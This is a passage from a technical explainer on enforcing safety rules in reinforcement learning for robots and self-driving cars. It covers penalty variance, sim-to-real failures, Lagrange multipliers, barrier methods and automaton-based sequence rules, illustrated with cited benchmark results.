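Suppose a car is learning to overtake. Each attempt ends in an accident with probability *q*, in which case the return R is −*p*. Otherwise R is between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went. Accidents lower the average return by *qp*. If *qp* is small, a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres can earn a higher average return than a cautious one, so the penalty has to be much larger than 1/*q*.

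The variance of the return is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Accidents alone contribute *qp*² to the first term, and the average return can be no further from zero than *qp* + (1 − *q*). Therefore

$$\text{Var}(R) \ge qp^2 - (qp + 1 - q)^2$$

When *q* is tiny and *p* is well above 1/*q*, the first term dominates and the variance is roughly *qp*². With an accident rate of one in a million and a penalty of 10 million, the variance is about 100 million and the standard deviation about 10,000. Without accidents, the standard deviation would be at most 1. The program would need 100 million attempts to estimate the average return to within about 1.

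The learning algorithm adjusts the probability of each action based on these returns, so its updates are noisy too. If each update uses 10,000 attempts, 99 updates out of 100 contain no accident and favour the policy that overtakes more often. The hundredth contains an accident with an enormous penalty, and the algorithm may make every action in that attempt less likely, including sensible ones.

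Training software often limits extreme rewards. The version of PPO that Huang and Ontañón used rescales rewards and then cuts them off, usually at −10 and 10. This keeps training stable, but once a rescaled penalty reaches the cut-off, raising it further has no effect. A designer could therefore set a penalty large enough to enforce the rule and still train the policy with one that is too small.

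Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return from the current situation, is a common way to reduce noise, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline is just as hard to estimate because it depends on the same rare accidents. Any algorithm that learns from average returns also needs 1/*q* attempts, on average, to see one accident. They therefore let the network choose only goals, such as a target speed or which cars to let pass. A conventional planner works out the path and enforces safety as a hard limit.

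*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies the same problem but suggests a different response. If ordinary driving contributes nothing to the estimate on average, the program can reduce the noise by using only critical events. A designer can create more of these events by staging near misses in a simulator.

Modest collision penalties can lead to few crashes, as they did for the self-play drivers. The penalty needs to be very large only when a small risk brings a real gain.

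This problem is much milder for the two-pedal rule. Pressing both pedals always breaks the rule, so the necessary penalty does not depend on how often the policy does it. With *p* fixed at 10, the penalty adds a variance of *q*(1 − *q*)*p*² per step, which is about 21 when the policy breaks the rule in 31 per cent of steps and only 0.0001 when it does so in one step in a million. The noise therefore shrinks as violations become rarer, unlike the noise from accidents, which grows because the penalty has to grow. The penalty for pressing both pedals also comes in the same step, so the algorithm can link it to the command that caused it. Rare violations still take time to find, because at ten decisions a second, a policy that breaks the rule once in a million steps does so about once every 28 hours of driving.

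### Situations absent from training

The penalty influences the policy only in situations that occur in training and in others that the network treats similarly. Suppose a car trains only on flat roads and then has to start on a steep hill. The network will still output a command for each pedal, but those commands were never tested on hills during training. If the hill resembles both a situation that calls for the accelerator and one that calls for the brake, the network may blend the two responses and press both pedals. Even a much larger penalty would not help, because the training data would still contain no hills.

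Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot exposes it to many new situations at once. For an action-level rule, only the network's inputs change, since a pair of pedal commands that breaks the rule in the simulator also breaks it on the real robot. State-level rules are more vulnerable because the same command can also have different effects. For example, a braking distance that was safe in the simulator may be too short on a real road.

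*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The policies were trained to keep a safety cost below a limit, using domain randomisation to vary the simulator's physics. They met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real robots. One reason is that randomised training averages the cost over many simulated worlds. If the cost is 0 in three worlds and 8 in a fourth, the average is 2, which satisfies a limit of 3. But a real robot that behaves like the one in the fourth world will exceed the limit every time.

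More variation did not solve the problem in a further test with a simulated race car. The researchers widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still broke the limit in a more realistic simulator that modelled tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. Policies did stay within the limit on both real robots when training included an extra penalty for situations in which different versions of the simulator gave different predictions of what would happen next.

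Violations can be frequent on real hardware even when training penalises them. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree H1 humanoid with constraints as terminations, the method used for the lunar robot. On the real H1, the policy broke limits such as maximum joint speed about ten times a second. A filter that corrected the policy's commands reduced this to 0.8 times a second. The same filter had prevented all violations in simulation, and the researchers link those that remained on the real robot to errors in estimating the forces on it.

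Good task performance after transfer does not show that a robot is still safe. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a real robot completed 61.1 per cent of its tasks whether or not a shield checked its actions. It had no collisions in 18 attempts with the shield, but its collision rate was 27.8 per cent without it.

A designer also can't assume that the violation rate in simulation will carry over to the real robot. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies for a robot arm in four matched settings. Each policy made 30 attempts per setting in simulation and 30 on the real arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The same kinds of mistake did recur. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and in reality. These policies had not trained with a penalty,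 but the result suggests that tuning a penalty until the simulated violation rate looks acceptable may not make the real rate acceptable.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful transfer from simulation to a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal. The researchers trained the policy to limit the average cost of its worst attempts, not just of all attempts, and it succeeded in 98.3 per cent of attempts in simulation. They also gave the trained network a safety score of 99.1 per cent, which is the share of tested situations in which the network's possible actions stay within safety margins despite small sensor errors. The score does not measure how often a real robot breaks a rule.

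## Letting the training algorithm set the penalty weight

A fixed penalty has to outweigh what the policy gains by breaking the rule, yet stay small enough that the robot still learns its task. For most rules, designers cannot calculate either bound in advance. Instead, they can state how often the robot may break the rule and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty until measured violations fall to that level.

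### A limit in place of a weight

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the task and the rule apart. At each step, the training program computes the reward and, separately, a *cost*. For the two-pedal rule, the cost is 1 if both pedals are down and 0 otherwise. Let J_R(π) be the average return of a policy π, and J_C(π) its average total cost, discounted in the same way. The problem is then

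$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A policy that presses both pedals in a share D of its steps has an average discounted cost of D/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a limit of 1 per cent of steps corresponds to *d* = 1. This limit does not depend on the size of the reward. If the designer later doubles the reward for speed, the limit is still 1 per cent of steps, whereas a fixed penalty would lose half its weight relative to the reward.

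Ordinary learning algorithms maximise a single number and cannot handle a separate limit. The usual solution, which Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply to characters in video games, is to combine the two quantities with a *multiplier* λ that is never negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

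The training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize L and adjusts λ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the expression in brackets is positive, so raising λ can lower L without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, L is smallest when λ falls to zero, which leaves L equal to the return. The policy with the highest L after this minimization therefore has the highest return of any policy that respects the limit.

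In practice the program alternates between two kinds of update. For the policy, *d* is a constant and drops out, so the policy simply trains on the reward *r* − λ*c*, where *c* is the cost of the step. This is the familiar subtracted penalty, with λ as its weight. For the multiplier, the program takes a small step that lowers L:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

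The step size η determines how quickly the multiplier responds. Too many violations raise the penalty and too few lower it.

### Three updates by hand

Roy and colleagues measure the cost as the share of recent steps that break the rule. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent of steps, η is 10 and λ starts at zero. In the first batch of driving, the policy breaks the rule by pressing both pedals in 31 per cent of steps, so λ rises by 10 × (0.31 − 0.01) = 3. The policy then trains with a penalty of 3 per violation, and the violation rate drops to 6 per cent. After another update, the rate drops to 0.5 per cent, which is below the limit, so λ falls slightly. The last column shows how λ would change with the same violation rates if the limit were zero.

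| Update | Violation rate | λ with a limit of 1% | λ with a limit of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 6% | 3.50 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 3.45 | 3.75 |

If the limit on the violation rate is zero, the multiplier λ can never fall, because the violation rate cannot be negative. Each update raises λ if the batch contains a violation and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For a rule with a finite threshold penalty, this is a crude but workable way to find a large enough penalty, because λ rises until it passes the threshold. But exploration noise still makes the robot press the second pedal occasionally, and each violation raises λ further, bringing the side effects that large penalties have on training.

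Roy and colleagues gave an agent a rule it could not obey, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. The multiplier grew throughout the first phase. The network that predicts returns became very inaccurate, and the agent's performance collapsed. To prevent this, they rescale the multipliers and the weight of the task reward so that they always add up to 1. A violated rule can still push the task reward's weight towards zero, but the numbers used in training stay bounded.

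Designers therefore tend to choose a small positive limit, which permits individual violations. At ten decisions a second, a car that meets a limit of 1 per cent may press both pedals once every ten seconds. It may also go without a violation for most of an hour and then hold both pedals down for 36 seconds, or hold them down throughout one drive in a hundred. All three patterns meet the limit because the constraint covers only the average.

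The multiplier can also fail to settle on a solution even when one exists. In the two-state example of Massiani and colleagues, no fixed penalty singles out the best permitted policy. A multiplier would climb past the tipping point of 10, and the policy would stop taking the risky action. The multiplier would then fall until the risky action returned. The risk averaged over training might be about right, but no single policy along the way would behave as intended.

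### Hand-tuned penalties as rules accumulate

Multipliers are attractive mainly because they spare the designer a search for the right penalty weights. Roy and colleagues measured how hard that search is. Their agent had to cross a small arena to a goal. It also had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven weights for each rule's penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for three million steps with every combination.

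With the marker rule alone, all seven weights produced agents that obeyed it, and many of those also reached the goal reliably. With the lava rule added, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that obeyed both rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid or an experienced engineer might have found a combination that worked, but the search gets harder with each added rule, because each one changes the right weights for the others.

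Multipliers worked well for each rule on its own. When the researchers imposed five rules at once, however, the agent obeyed all of them but never learned to reach the goal, much like the legged robots that respond to heavy penalties by standing still. The researchers solved this by treating success as one more constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. While the agent fell short of that, the multiplier for success also increased the weight of the ordinary task reward. The agent then learned the task and met all five limits within ten million steps, fewer steps than four of the runs in the grid search. In a larger and more realistic game world, an agent trained with the same method satisfied four rules after up to 50 million steps.

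These limits set how often the policy may break a rule, which is usually what the designer of a game character wants. It doesn't matter if the character steps in lava once in a hundred steps.

### Eleven constraints on a walking robot

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, applied the idea to real legged robots. Controllers for such robots often have ten or more reward terms, and tuning their weights can take months. The researchers kept three reward terms, which encouraged the robot to follow the commanded velocity, use little torque and move smoothly. They turned the rest into eleven constraints, including ones on joint angles, joint speeds, torques, body contact and gait. They took many of the limits from the robot's technical description.

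They did not use a multiplier. Their algorithm adds a *logarithmic barrier* for each constraint to the return:

$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\bigl(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\bigr)$$

The logarithm falls more and more steeply as the cost approaches its limit. Its slope acts as a penalty weight of 1/(*t* × slack), where the slack is the distance left to the limit, so halving the slack doubles the weight. Far from the limit, the barrier has almost no influence. An untrained policy usually starts beyond the limit, where the logarithm is undefined, so the program temporarily raises each limit to just above the current cost and lowers it as the policy improves.

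This worked with the same settings for *t* on seven simulated robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, six with four legs and one with two. Only the reward weight for torque needed adjusting from robot to robot. Six of the constraints limited how often something undesirable happened, and five of those set the limit at 2.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues would have preferred a limit of zero for conditions that should hold at every step, but they found it hard to meet with a policy that acts partly at random.

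All seven robots met the limits in simulation. One of them, Raibo, then walked outdoors for about 25 minutes while its sensors recorded the joints. The average violation was 0.7 per cent for joint angles, 0.1 per cent for joint speeds and 0.2 per cent for torques, all far below 2.5 per cent. Raibo has twelve joints and makes a hundred decisions a second, so if the sensors logged every joint once per decision, 0.7 per cent is more than 12,000 joint-angle readings outside the desired range. That is harmless when the range is a matter of style or has a safety margin, but it would not be acceptable for a rule that must never be broken.

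The researchers also compared how much tuning penalties and constraints required. They started with a simple simulated walker that bumped its body, slipped and ignored the desired gait, and they corrected these faults one at a time. With penalties, this took nine rounds of training. They had to raise the penalty for body contact from 1 to 100 to 10,000 before contact disappeared. They raised the penalty for slipping in the same steps, but at 10,000 the robot's velocity reward fell from 0.96 to 0.78, so they lowered the penalty to 1,000. Correcting the gait then made the slipping slightly worse. With constraints, they needed three rounds, one per fault, and the final robot scored better on velocity, slipping and gait. This was a single scenario designed by advocates of constraints, and an engineer with better first guesses would have needed fewer rounds. But each constraint's limit had a physical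 meaning, such as a slip of 0.1 metres per second, whereas the researchers had no physical basis for choosing a penalty of 10,000.

Constraints also carried over better to a new robot. ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy as Raibo, walked badly when trained with twelve reward terms tuned for Raibo, because the size of each term changed with the body. With constraints, the two robots walked about equally well. On Raibo, the policy trained with the tuned rewards at first followed velocity commands more closely than the constrained policy, and the gap closed only when Kim and colleagues changed the shape of their velocity reward.

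The barrier also has a setting, *t*, that must be tuned. With *t* at 100, Raibo's joint-angle violations settled at 1.5 per cent. A value of 10 reduced them to 0.4 per cent but lowered task reward. At 1,000, unwanted body motion, which was also constrained, exceeded its limit, at 0.45 instead of 0.35.

### Policies that take images and language

*Vision-language-action models* are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output robot commands. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so their safety depends on what the recordings contain. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model further with constrained reinforcement learning. They defined the safety requirements, then provoked a wide range of unsafe behaviour and used it to constrain the policy. According to PaperNotes' summary of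 the paper, in tasks where a mobile robot handled objects, the total cost of safety violations fell by 83.58 per cent and task performance rose by 3.85 per cent.

About a sixth of the violation cost therefore remained after training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) attributes this to the multiplier method itself, which limits the expected total cost and so tends to leave either some violations or too much caution. Its own method gives safety priority over reward instead of weighing one against the other. A second network learns from camera images to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Where avoidance is possible, training maximises the task reward, but near the boundary it only teaches the robot to return to safety. The images had no cost labels, so a vision-language model scored them against written criteria. Across five benchmarks, the safety cost was on average 57 per cent lower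 than SafeVLA's, and the success rate was 0.13 higher.

*VLSA* (2025) objects to this approach because nothing enforces the limits once the robot is running, which is equally true of a fixed penalty. The paper proposes adding an explicit safety layer between the model and the robot.

### Correcting violations faster

A multiplier responds slowly because it is a running total of past violations. It can also rise much faster than it falls. With a limit of 1 per cent and η at 10, λ can rise by almost 10 in one update but fall by at most 0.1. If it overshoots by 2, it needs at least twenty updates to come down, and the policy is too cautious in the meantime. Once λ is low again, violations can become more frequent before it rises enough to curb them. Two algorithms from 2026 address this by adding a correction that depends on the current violation and vanishes when the policy is within the limit.

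Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, subtract the square of the excess as well as the usual penalty. Writing φ for the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, the total deduction is

$$\lambda\varphi + \frac{\beta}{2}\,[\varphi]_+^2$$

where [φ]₊ means φ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The effective penalty weight is then λ + β[φ]₊, so it jumps as soon as violations appear and drops as soon as they stop. In theory, a finite β is enough to make a solution of this problem a solution of the original constrained one, at least locally. A second version, with what the researchers call momentum, also changes λ according to whether violations are rising or falling. In the hand calculation above, the violation rate fell from 31 to 6 per cent before the second update, and this version would have raised λ by less than 0.5 in response.

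They tested the method on a simulated ANYmal C with three limits: joint positions out of range in at most 1 per cent of cases, joint speeds in 0.1 per cent and torques in 0.005 per cent. The results over the last 100 training steps were:

| Method | Position | Speed | Torque | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.19 |
| Plain multiplier | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
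| Pure penalty (P3O) | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.0013% | 25.65 |
| PPO-EAL with momentum | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

The plain multiplier also met all three limits, with a reward only 2 per cent lower. P3O, which penalises only the excess over the limit, went further than the first constraint required, narrowly violated the second and lost the most reward. The table shows only one random seed. When Ding and colleagues repeated the momentum run with four other seeds, three exceeded at least one limit, although the average over all five met them. Raising β did not help, since the two largest values they tried also led to violations.

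The difference was larger on real hardware. A robot arm had to slide a gear onto a shaft and turn it until the teeth meshed. Contact forces could exceed 15 newtons in at most 0.2 per cent of steps. Ordinary PPO succeeded in 30 per cent of 20 attempts and PPO-EAL in 80 per cent. In the successful attempts, the peak force averaged 53 newtons with PPO, 29 with PPO-EAL and 22 with momentum, so even the gentlest policy exceeded 15 newtons at some point in a typical success. Ding and colleagues describe their constraints as soft for this reason, and plan to add a shield.

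Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also penalise the squared excess, but scale it by how strongly the cost reacts to changes in the network's weights. Let *g* be the excess and ‖∇*g*‖ its slope, meaning how fast it changes as the weights move in the steepest direction. The shortest step that would bring the policy back to the limit then has a length of about *g*/‖∇*g*‖. If the excess is 2 and the slope is 4, that is a step of 0.5. If the slope is only 0.1, it is a step of 20. A fixed penalty does the opposite and pushes hardest where the slope is steep, which is where the policy is most likely to overshoot. CSPO therefore uses the effective weight

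$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{[g]_+}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

where α is the fraction of the excess that a correction should remove. The researchers chose 0.85 for running tasks, where violations can be sudden, and 0.3 for navigation, and they cap and smooth the scaling because the slope is a noisy estimate.

CSPO was compared with eleven other algorithms on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25 per episode. It met the limit in all nine. In the four navigation tasks, it earned more reward than any other algorithm that met the limit. It did poorly in HalfCheetah, a running task, where its return was about 2,000 and an older method reached 2,900 within the same limit.

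### Constraints or penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should stop using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. Part of their case is a simple example of minimising cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* below a limit. With a penalty weight below 1, the solution exceeds the limit. With a weight above 1, sin *x* falls to zero, which leaves cos *x* far higher than necessary. No weight gives the right answer, which lies between these two solutions. Plain multiplier updates do not converge on this problem, but they do if the multiplier also responds to the current violation, roughly as in PPO-EAL.

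The researchers also point to the effort of tuning a penalty weight. In a small classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, gave an average right at this minimum, whereas 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. At the minimum, the classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the nearest penalty weight that met the requirement. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight, but they argue that a step size can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still lead to the right solution. The multiplier added about 5 per cent to the computing time of a run.

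Their last argument is that a permitted violation rate makes a team easier to hold accountable than a penalty does. Lowering a penalty from 10 to 5 looks like routine tuning, even if the robot now breaks the rule twice as often. Raising the permitted rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent visibly relaxes the requirement, and anyone can check whether the robot meets it.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties are simple, suit preferences that have no clear threshold, and often work well enough. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a policy that meets a limit in training may exceed it elsewhere. They are right that penalties have this last problem too, but this means neither method guarantees that the robot will stay within the limit on an unfamiliar road.

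The critique also does not apply to penalties on only the excess over the limit. If the limit for the two-pedal rule is zero, every violation is an excess, so a fixed penalty per violation is exempt. With a weight above the threshold, this penalty has the same optimal policies as the constraint. The designer can calculate a sufficient weight, so there is no need to search for one with a multiplier. If the limit is 1 per cent, the same penalty also applies to violations that the designer meant to allow, and the critique applies in full.

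The evidence usually cited against dedicated constrained algorithms comes from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2019 by Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI. They proposed constrained learning as the standard way to state safety problems and built Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks, to compare algorithms. According to Belouadah and colleagues, simple methods such as the multiplier did as well as or better than more elaborate ones such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO computes each update with a computationally intensive approximation intended to keep the policy within the limit. The benchmark results favour adaptive penalties over complicated algorithms, but not fixed penalties over constraints, because a multiplier needs a stated limit to adapt.

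The 2026 comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, on a successor to Safety Gym, mostly supports the older finding. For the four navigation tasks, it gives these returns, with the cost per episode in brackets:

| Task | Plain multiplier | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
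| CarButton | 0.5 (25.8) | 0.9 (33.3) | 0.7 (23.4) |

CPO exceeded the limit of 25 in three tasks, and the plain multiplier exceeded it in two, by smaller margins. A barrier method that Kim and colleagues had adapted for their robots exceeded it in eight of the nine tasks overall, which suggests that their good results depended heavily on their modifications and settings. EPO, an adaptive penalty from 2024, stayed within the limit in eight of the nine but usually earned less reward than CSPO. Like PPO-EAL, CSPO combines a multiplier with a penalty on the amount over the limit, so the most successful recent methods no longer fall clearly on either side of the dispute.

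If the permitted outputs have a simple enough structure, Ramirez and colleagues advise building the requirement into the network, so that it holds throughout training and needs no weight or limit. The two-pedal rule is one such case, since a single signed output for both pedals satisfies it.

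## Rules that span several steps

A policy with a single signed output can't apply both pedals at once, but it can still brake in one step and accelerate in the next. At ten decisions a second, it could switch pedals ten times a second without breaking the two-pedal rule. To prevent this, a designer might forbid accelerating for two steps after any braking. This is a sequence rule, so the penalty has to depend on recent commands.

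The policy also needs a record of the past. Suppose that in some situation accelerating is worth 1 more than coasting, the penalty is 5, and the car braked during the last two steps in 10 per cent of cases. A policy that cannot tell these cases from the others loses 0.5 on average by accelerating, which is less than it gains, so it always accelerates and breaks the rule in 10 per cent of cases. If the car braked recently in 30 per cent of cases, the average loss is 1.5, so the policy always coasts, even in the 70 per cent of cases where the rule allows accelerating. A policy that received a record of recent braking could accelerate in exactly the permitted cases.

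For a two-step rule, the designer could add the last two commands to the observation. A ten-second rule would need a hundred past commands, even though it depends only on how long ago the car last braked.

### A finite automaton as a rule monitor

A *finite automaton* is a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and the symbol and the current state determine the next state. For the braking rule, the program first translates each command into one of three symbols: brake, coast or accelerate. The automaton then needs five states:

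| Current state | After "brake" | After "coast" | After "accelerate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Wait 2 | Free | Free |
| Wait 2 | Wait 2 | Wait 1 | Violation A |
| Wait 1 | Wait 2 | Free | Violation B |
| Violation A | Wait 2 | Free | Violation B |
| Violation B | Wait 2 | Free | Free |

The number after "Wait" is the number of steps for which the accelerator must stay released. There are two violation states because a car that accelerates immediately after braking can break the rule again in the next step, while a car that accelerates one step later cannot. Entering either of them costs 1, and every other state costs nothing. A short drive looks like this:

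| Step | Symbol | New state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brake | Wait 2 | 0 |
| 2 | coast | Wait 1 | 0 |
| 3 | accelerate | Violation B | 1 |
| 4 | accelerate | Free | 0 |
| 5 | brake | Wait 2 | 0 |
| 6 | coast | Wait 1 | 0 |
| 7 | coast | Free | 0 |
| 8 | accelerate | Free | 0 |

The car accelerates in steps 3, 4 and 8, but only step 3 has a cost. The training program can subtract *k* times this cost from the reward, or use a multiplier to hold the average cost below a limit. It also adds the automaton's state to the policy's observation, for instance as five numbers, with one set to 1 and the rest to 0. The sequence rule then behaves like an action-level rule, because the automaton's state and the command together determine whether the car breaks it. The car can always comply by coasting, so the bound (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) on the threshold penalty also applies.

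It is easy to make mistakes when translating a rule into symbols. The self-play cars that Sisask and colleagues trained in Tartu received a penalty if any part of the car touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has passed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light changes. This difference caused most of the red-light violations the researchers inspected. Automata using these two tests would enforce different rules, even if both automata worked perfectly.

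### Warnings before a violation

Quint and colleagues built their rules from a function that produces symbols, an automaton that reads them, and a function that assigns a cost to each state. For their no-dithering rule, the automaton only needs to track the latest run of alternating left and right moves. The cost is applied at the fourth move, so the policy gets no signal during the first three that it is approaching a violation.

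They therefore added a learned warning. From recorded attempts, the program estimates how many steps on average separate each automaton state *q* from the next violation. It turns this number, *t*(*q*), into a danger score between 0 and 1:

$$\Phi(q) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t(q)/t_0}$$

The baseline *t*₀ is the length of an attempt divided by the permitted number of violations. If an attempt lasts 1,000 steps and may contain 25 violations, *t*₀ is 40. A state that leads to a violation after 10 steps then has a score of 0.84, and one that leads to a violation after 200 steps has a score of 0.03. When the automaton moves from state *q* to state *q′*, the program adds the cost

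$$\beta\,\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(q') - \Phi(q)\bigr)$$

where β sets the strength of the warning. Moving from the safer of these two states to the more dangerous one costs about 0.8β, and moving back refunds about the same amount. Over a whole attempt, the charges and refunds cancel except for a term that depends on the first and last states, so the warning should speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In Safety Gym, it improved the return at a given cost only when the penalty was light.

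Showing the automaton's state to the policy had a larger effect. Quint and colleagues tested this on 12 Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. A multiplier adjusted the penalty in every run. The table gives results for half of the tasks, as percentages of what an unconstrained robot achieved:

| Task | Return without state | Return with state | Violations without state | Violations with state |
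|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 91.8 | 75.0 | 92.5 | 42.7 |
| PointPush1 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 49.6 | 4.2 |
| CarPush1 | 88.2 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 3.2 |
| PointPush2 | 67.0 | 93.8 | 29.5 | 17.3 |
| CarPush2 | 2.5 | 25.6 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| CarButton2 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 14.7 |

Violations at the end of training fell in nine of the 12 tasks and rose in three. The return fell in five tasks, including the first three in the table, where the robot touched far fewer hazards. The total cost over training fell in 11 tasks, typically by about 40 per cent, and by more than 80 per cent in PointPush1 and CarPush1. Quint and colleagues count six tasks in which return and cost both improved. That is correct for total cost, but only four tasks combined a higher return with fewer violations at the end of training.

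These tasks did not really test memory. The automaton's symbol was the robot's strongest hazard reading, rounded to one of ten levels, so the automaton's state mostly repeated what the sensors already measured. The benefit probably came from presenting the relevant number more clearly.

Quint and colleagues tested the no-dithering rule in other simulations. In the video game Breakout, adding a small fixed penalty and the automaton's state reduced dithering from 0.12 to 0.0008 violations per 100 steps, and the average score hardly changed. In Seaquest, dithering fell from 1.61 to 0.08, but the score also fell, from 2,250 to 1,609. The comparison agents had neither the penalty nor the state, so these results do not separate the two effects. For a simulated running robot, dithering fell steadily from 81 to 17 violations per attempt as the penalty grew across five settings, while the reward first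 rose from 1,459 to 2,524 and then dropped to 639. Some dithering evidently made the robot run worse, but removing most of it lowered the reward overall.

### Steering rules for a simulated car

The same framework has one detailed test in driving, a master's thesis titled *Formal Language Constraints in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Vehicles*. In it, Bienhoff (2020) trained a car in CARLA to follow directions to a destination. The policy received a camera image, measurements such as speed, and a navigation command such as "turn left". It chose among seven steering angles, numbered here from −3 (sharp left) to 3 (sharp right). Training used the reward from the original CARLA paper, which barely penalizes a total wreck, but a collision also ended the attempt, so the car could earn no further reward.

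Bienhoff tested three rules, one at a time:

- The strict turn rule forbids steering right at all when the command is "turn left", and vice versa. The current command and action settle the matter, so this rule needs no memory.
- The loose turn rule forbids a moderate or sharp turn in the wrong direction, but forbids a slight one only if it follows another in the previous step. Its automaton has five states.
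- The dithering rule forbids swinging from one side to the other by four or more points between consecutive steps. Smaller swings add up. If the car steers slightly right, left, right and left again, the nine-state automaton passes through 1, −2, 3 and −4, and the fourth step is a violation. Steering straight resets it.

For each rule, Bienhoff tried five penalties with and without the automaton's state in the observation, and trained ten cars with different random seeds for every combination. After two million steps, the cars without any rule reached their destination in 26.8 per cent of attempts, crashed in 57.5 per cent and ran out of time in the rest. These are the collision rates with the rules:

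| Rule | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict turn, state hidden | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.6% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Strict turn, state shown | 57.8% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| Loose turn, state hidden | 56.8% | 55.6% | 52.1% | 53.3% | 52.1% |
| Loose turn, state shown | 55.0% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Dithering, state hidden | 54.5% | 54.8% | 57.2% | 54.7% | 54.3% |
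| Dithering, state shown | 55.9% | 55.1% | 56.1% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

Of the 30 collision rates, 29 are below 57.5 per cent, the average for the ten cars without a rule, but the average improvement is only about 3.4 points. The 29 lower rates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because all 30 are compared with the same average, which is uncertain by about two points. The success rate stayed between 25.5 and 27.1 per cent, and cars that crashed less often mostly ran out of time instead. With the strict turn rule and a penalty of 10, the collision rate fell by 13 points and the share of timeouts almost doubled, from 15.7 to 30.1 per cent. In one run with the loose turn rule, the car had learned by the halfway point to do almost nothing, and 94 per cent of its attempts timed out.

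Bienhoff recommends penalties of 1 to 2, which is 2 to 5 per cent of the return from a successful drive. Bienhoff also argues that showing the policy the automaton's state helps with the dithering rule, because that rule's automaton is more complex. The final results give this second claim little support. With the dithering rule, the cars' average collision rate was 55.5 per cent with the state shown and 55.1 per cent with it hidden. Halfway through training, showing the state had lowered the rate by about one percentage point.

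The thesis reports collisions but not how often the cars broke the three rules. The penalties may have worked much better than the table suggests, since a car can steer smoothly and still hit something.

### Small programs that block events

Writing an automaton by hand becomes tedious when there are many rules. *Scenario-based programming* lets the designer write each rule as a small separate program instead. The programs run side by side and pause at the same points. At each pause, each program can request, wait for or block events. The system then selects an event that at least one program requests and none blocks. For a water tank, one program might request hot water three times and another cold water three times. A third program can make the hot and cold additions alternate by blocking two of the same kind in a row, and the other two programs stay unchanged.

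Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected such programs to the reward. During training, each action of the agent counts as an event. If a program blocks that event, the agent still carries out the action, but its reward changes from R̃ to

$$R = \alpha\tilde{R} - \Delta$$

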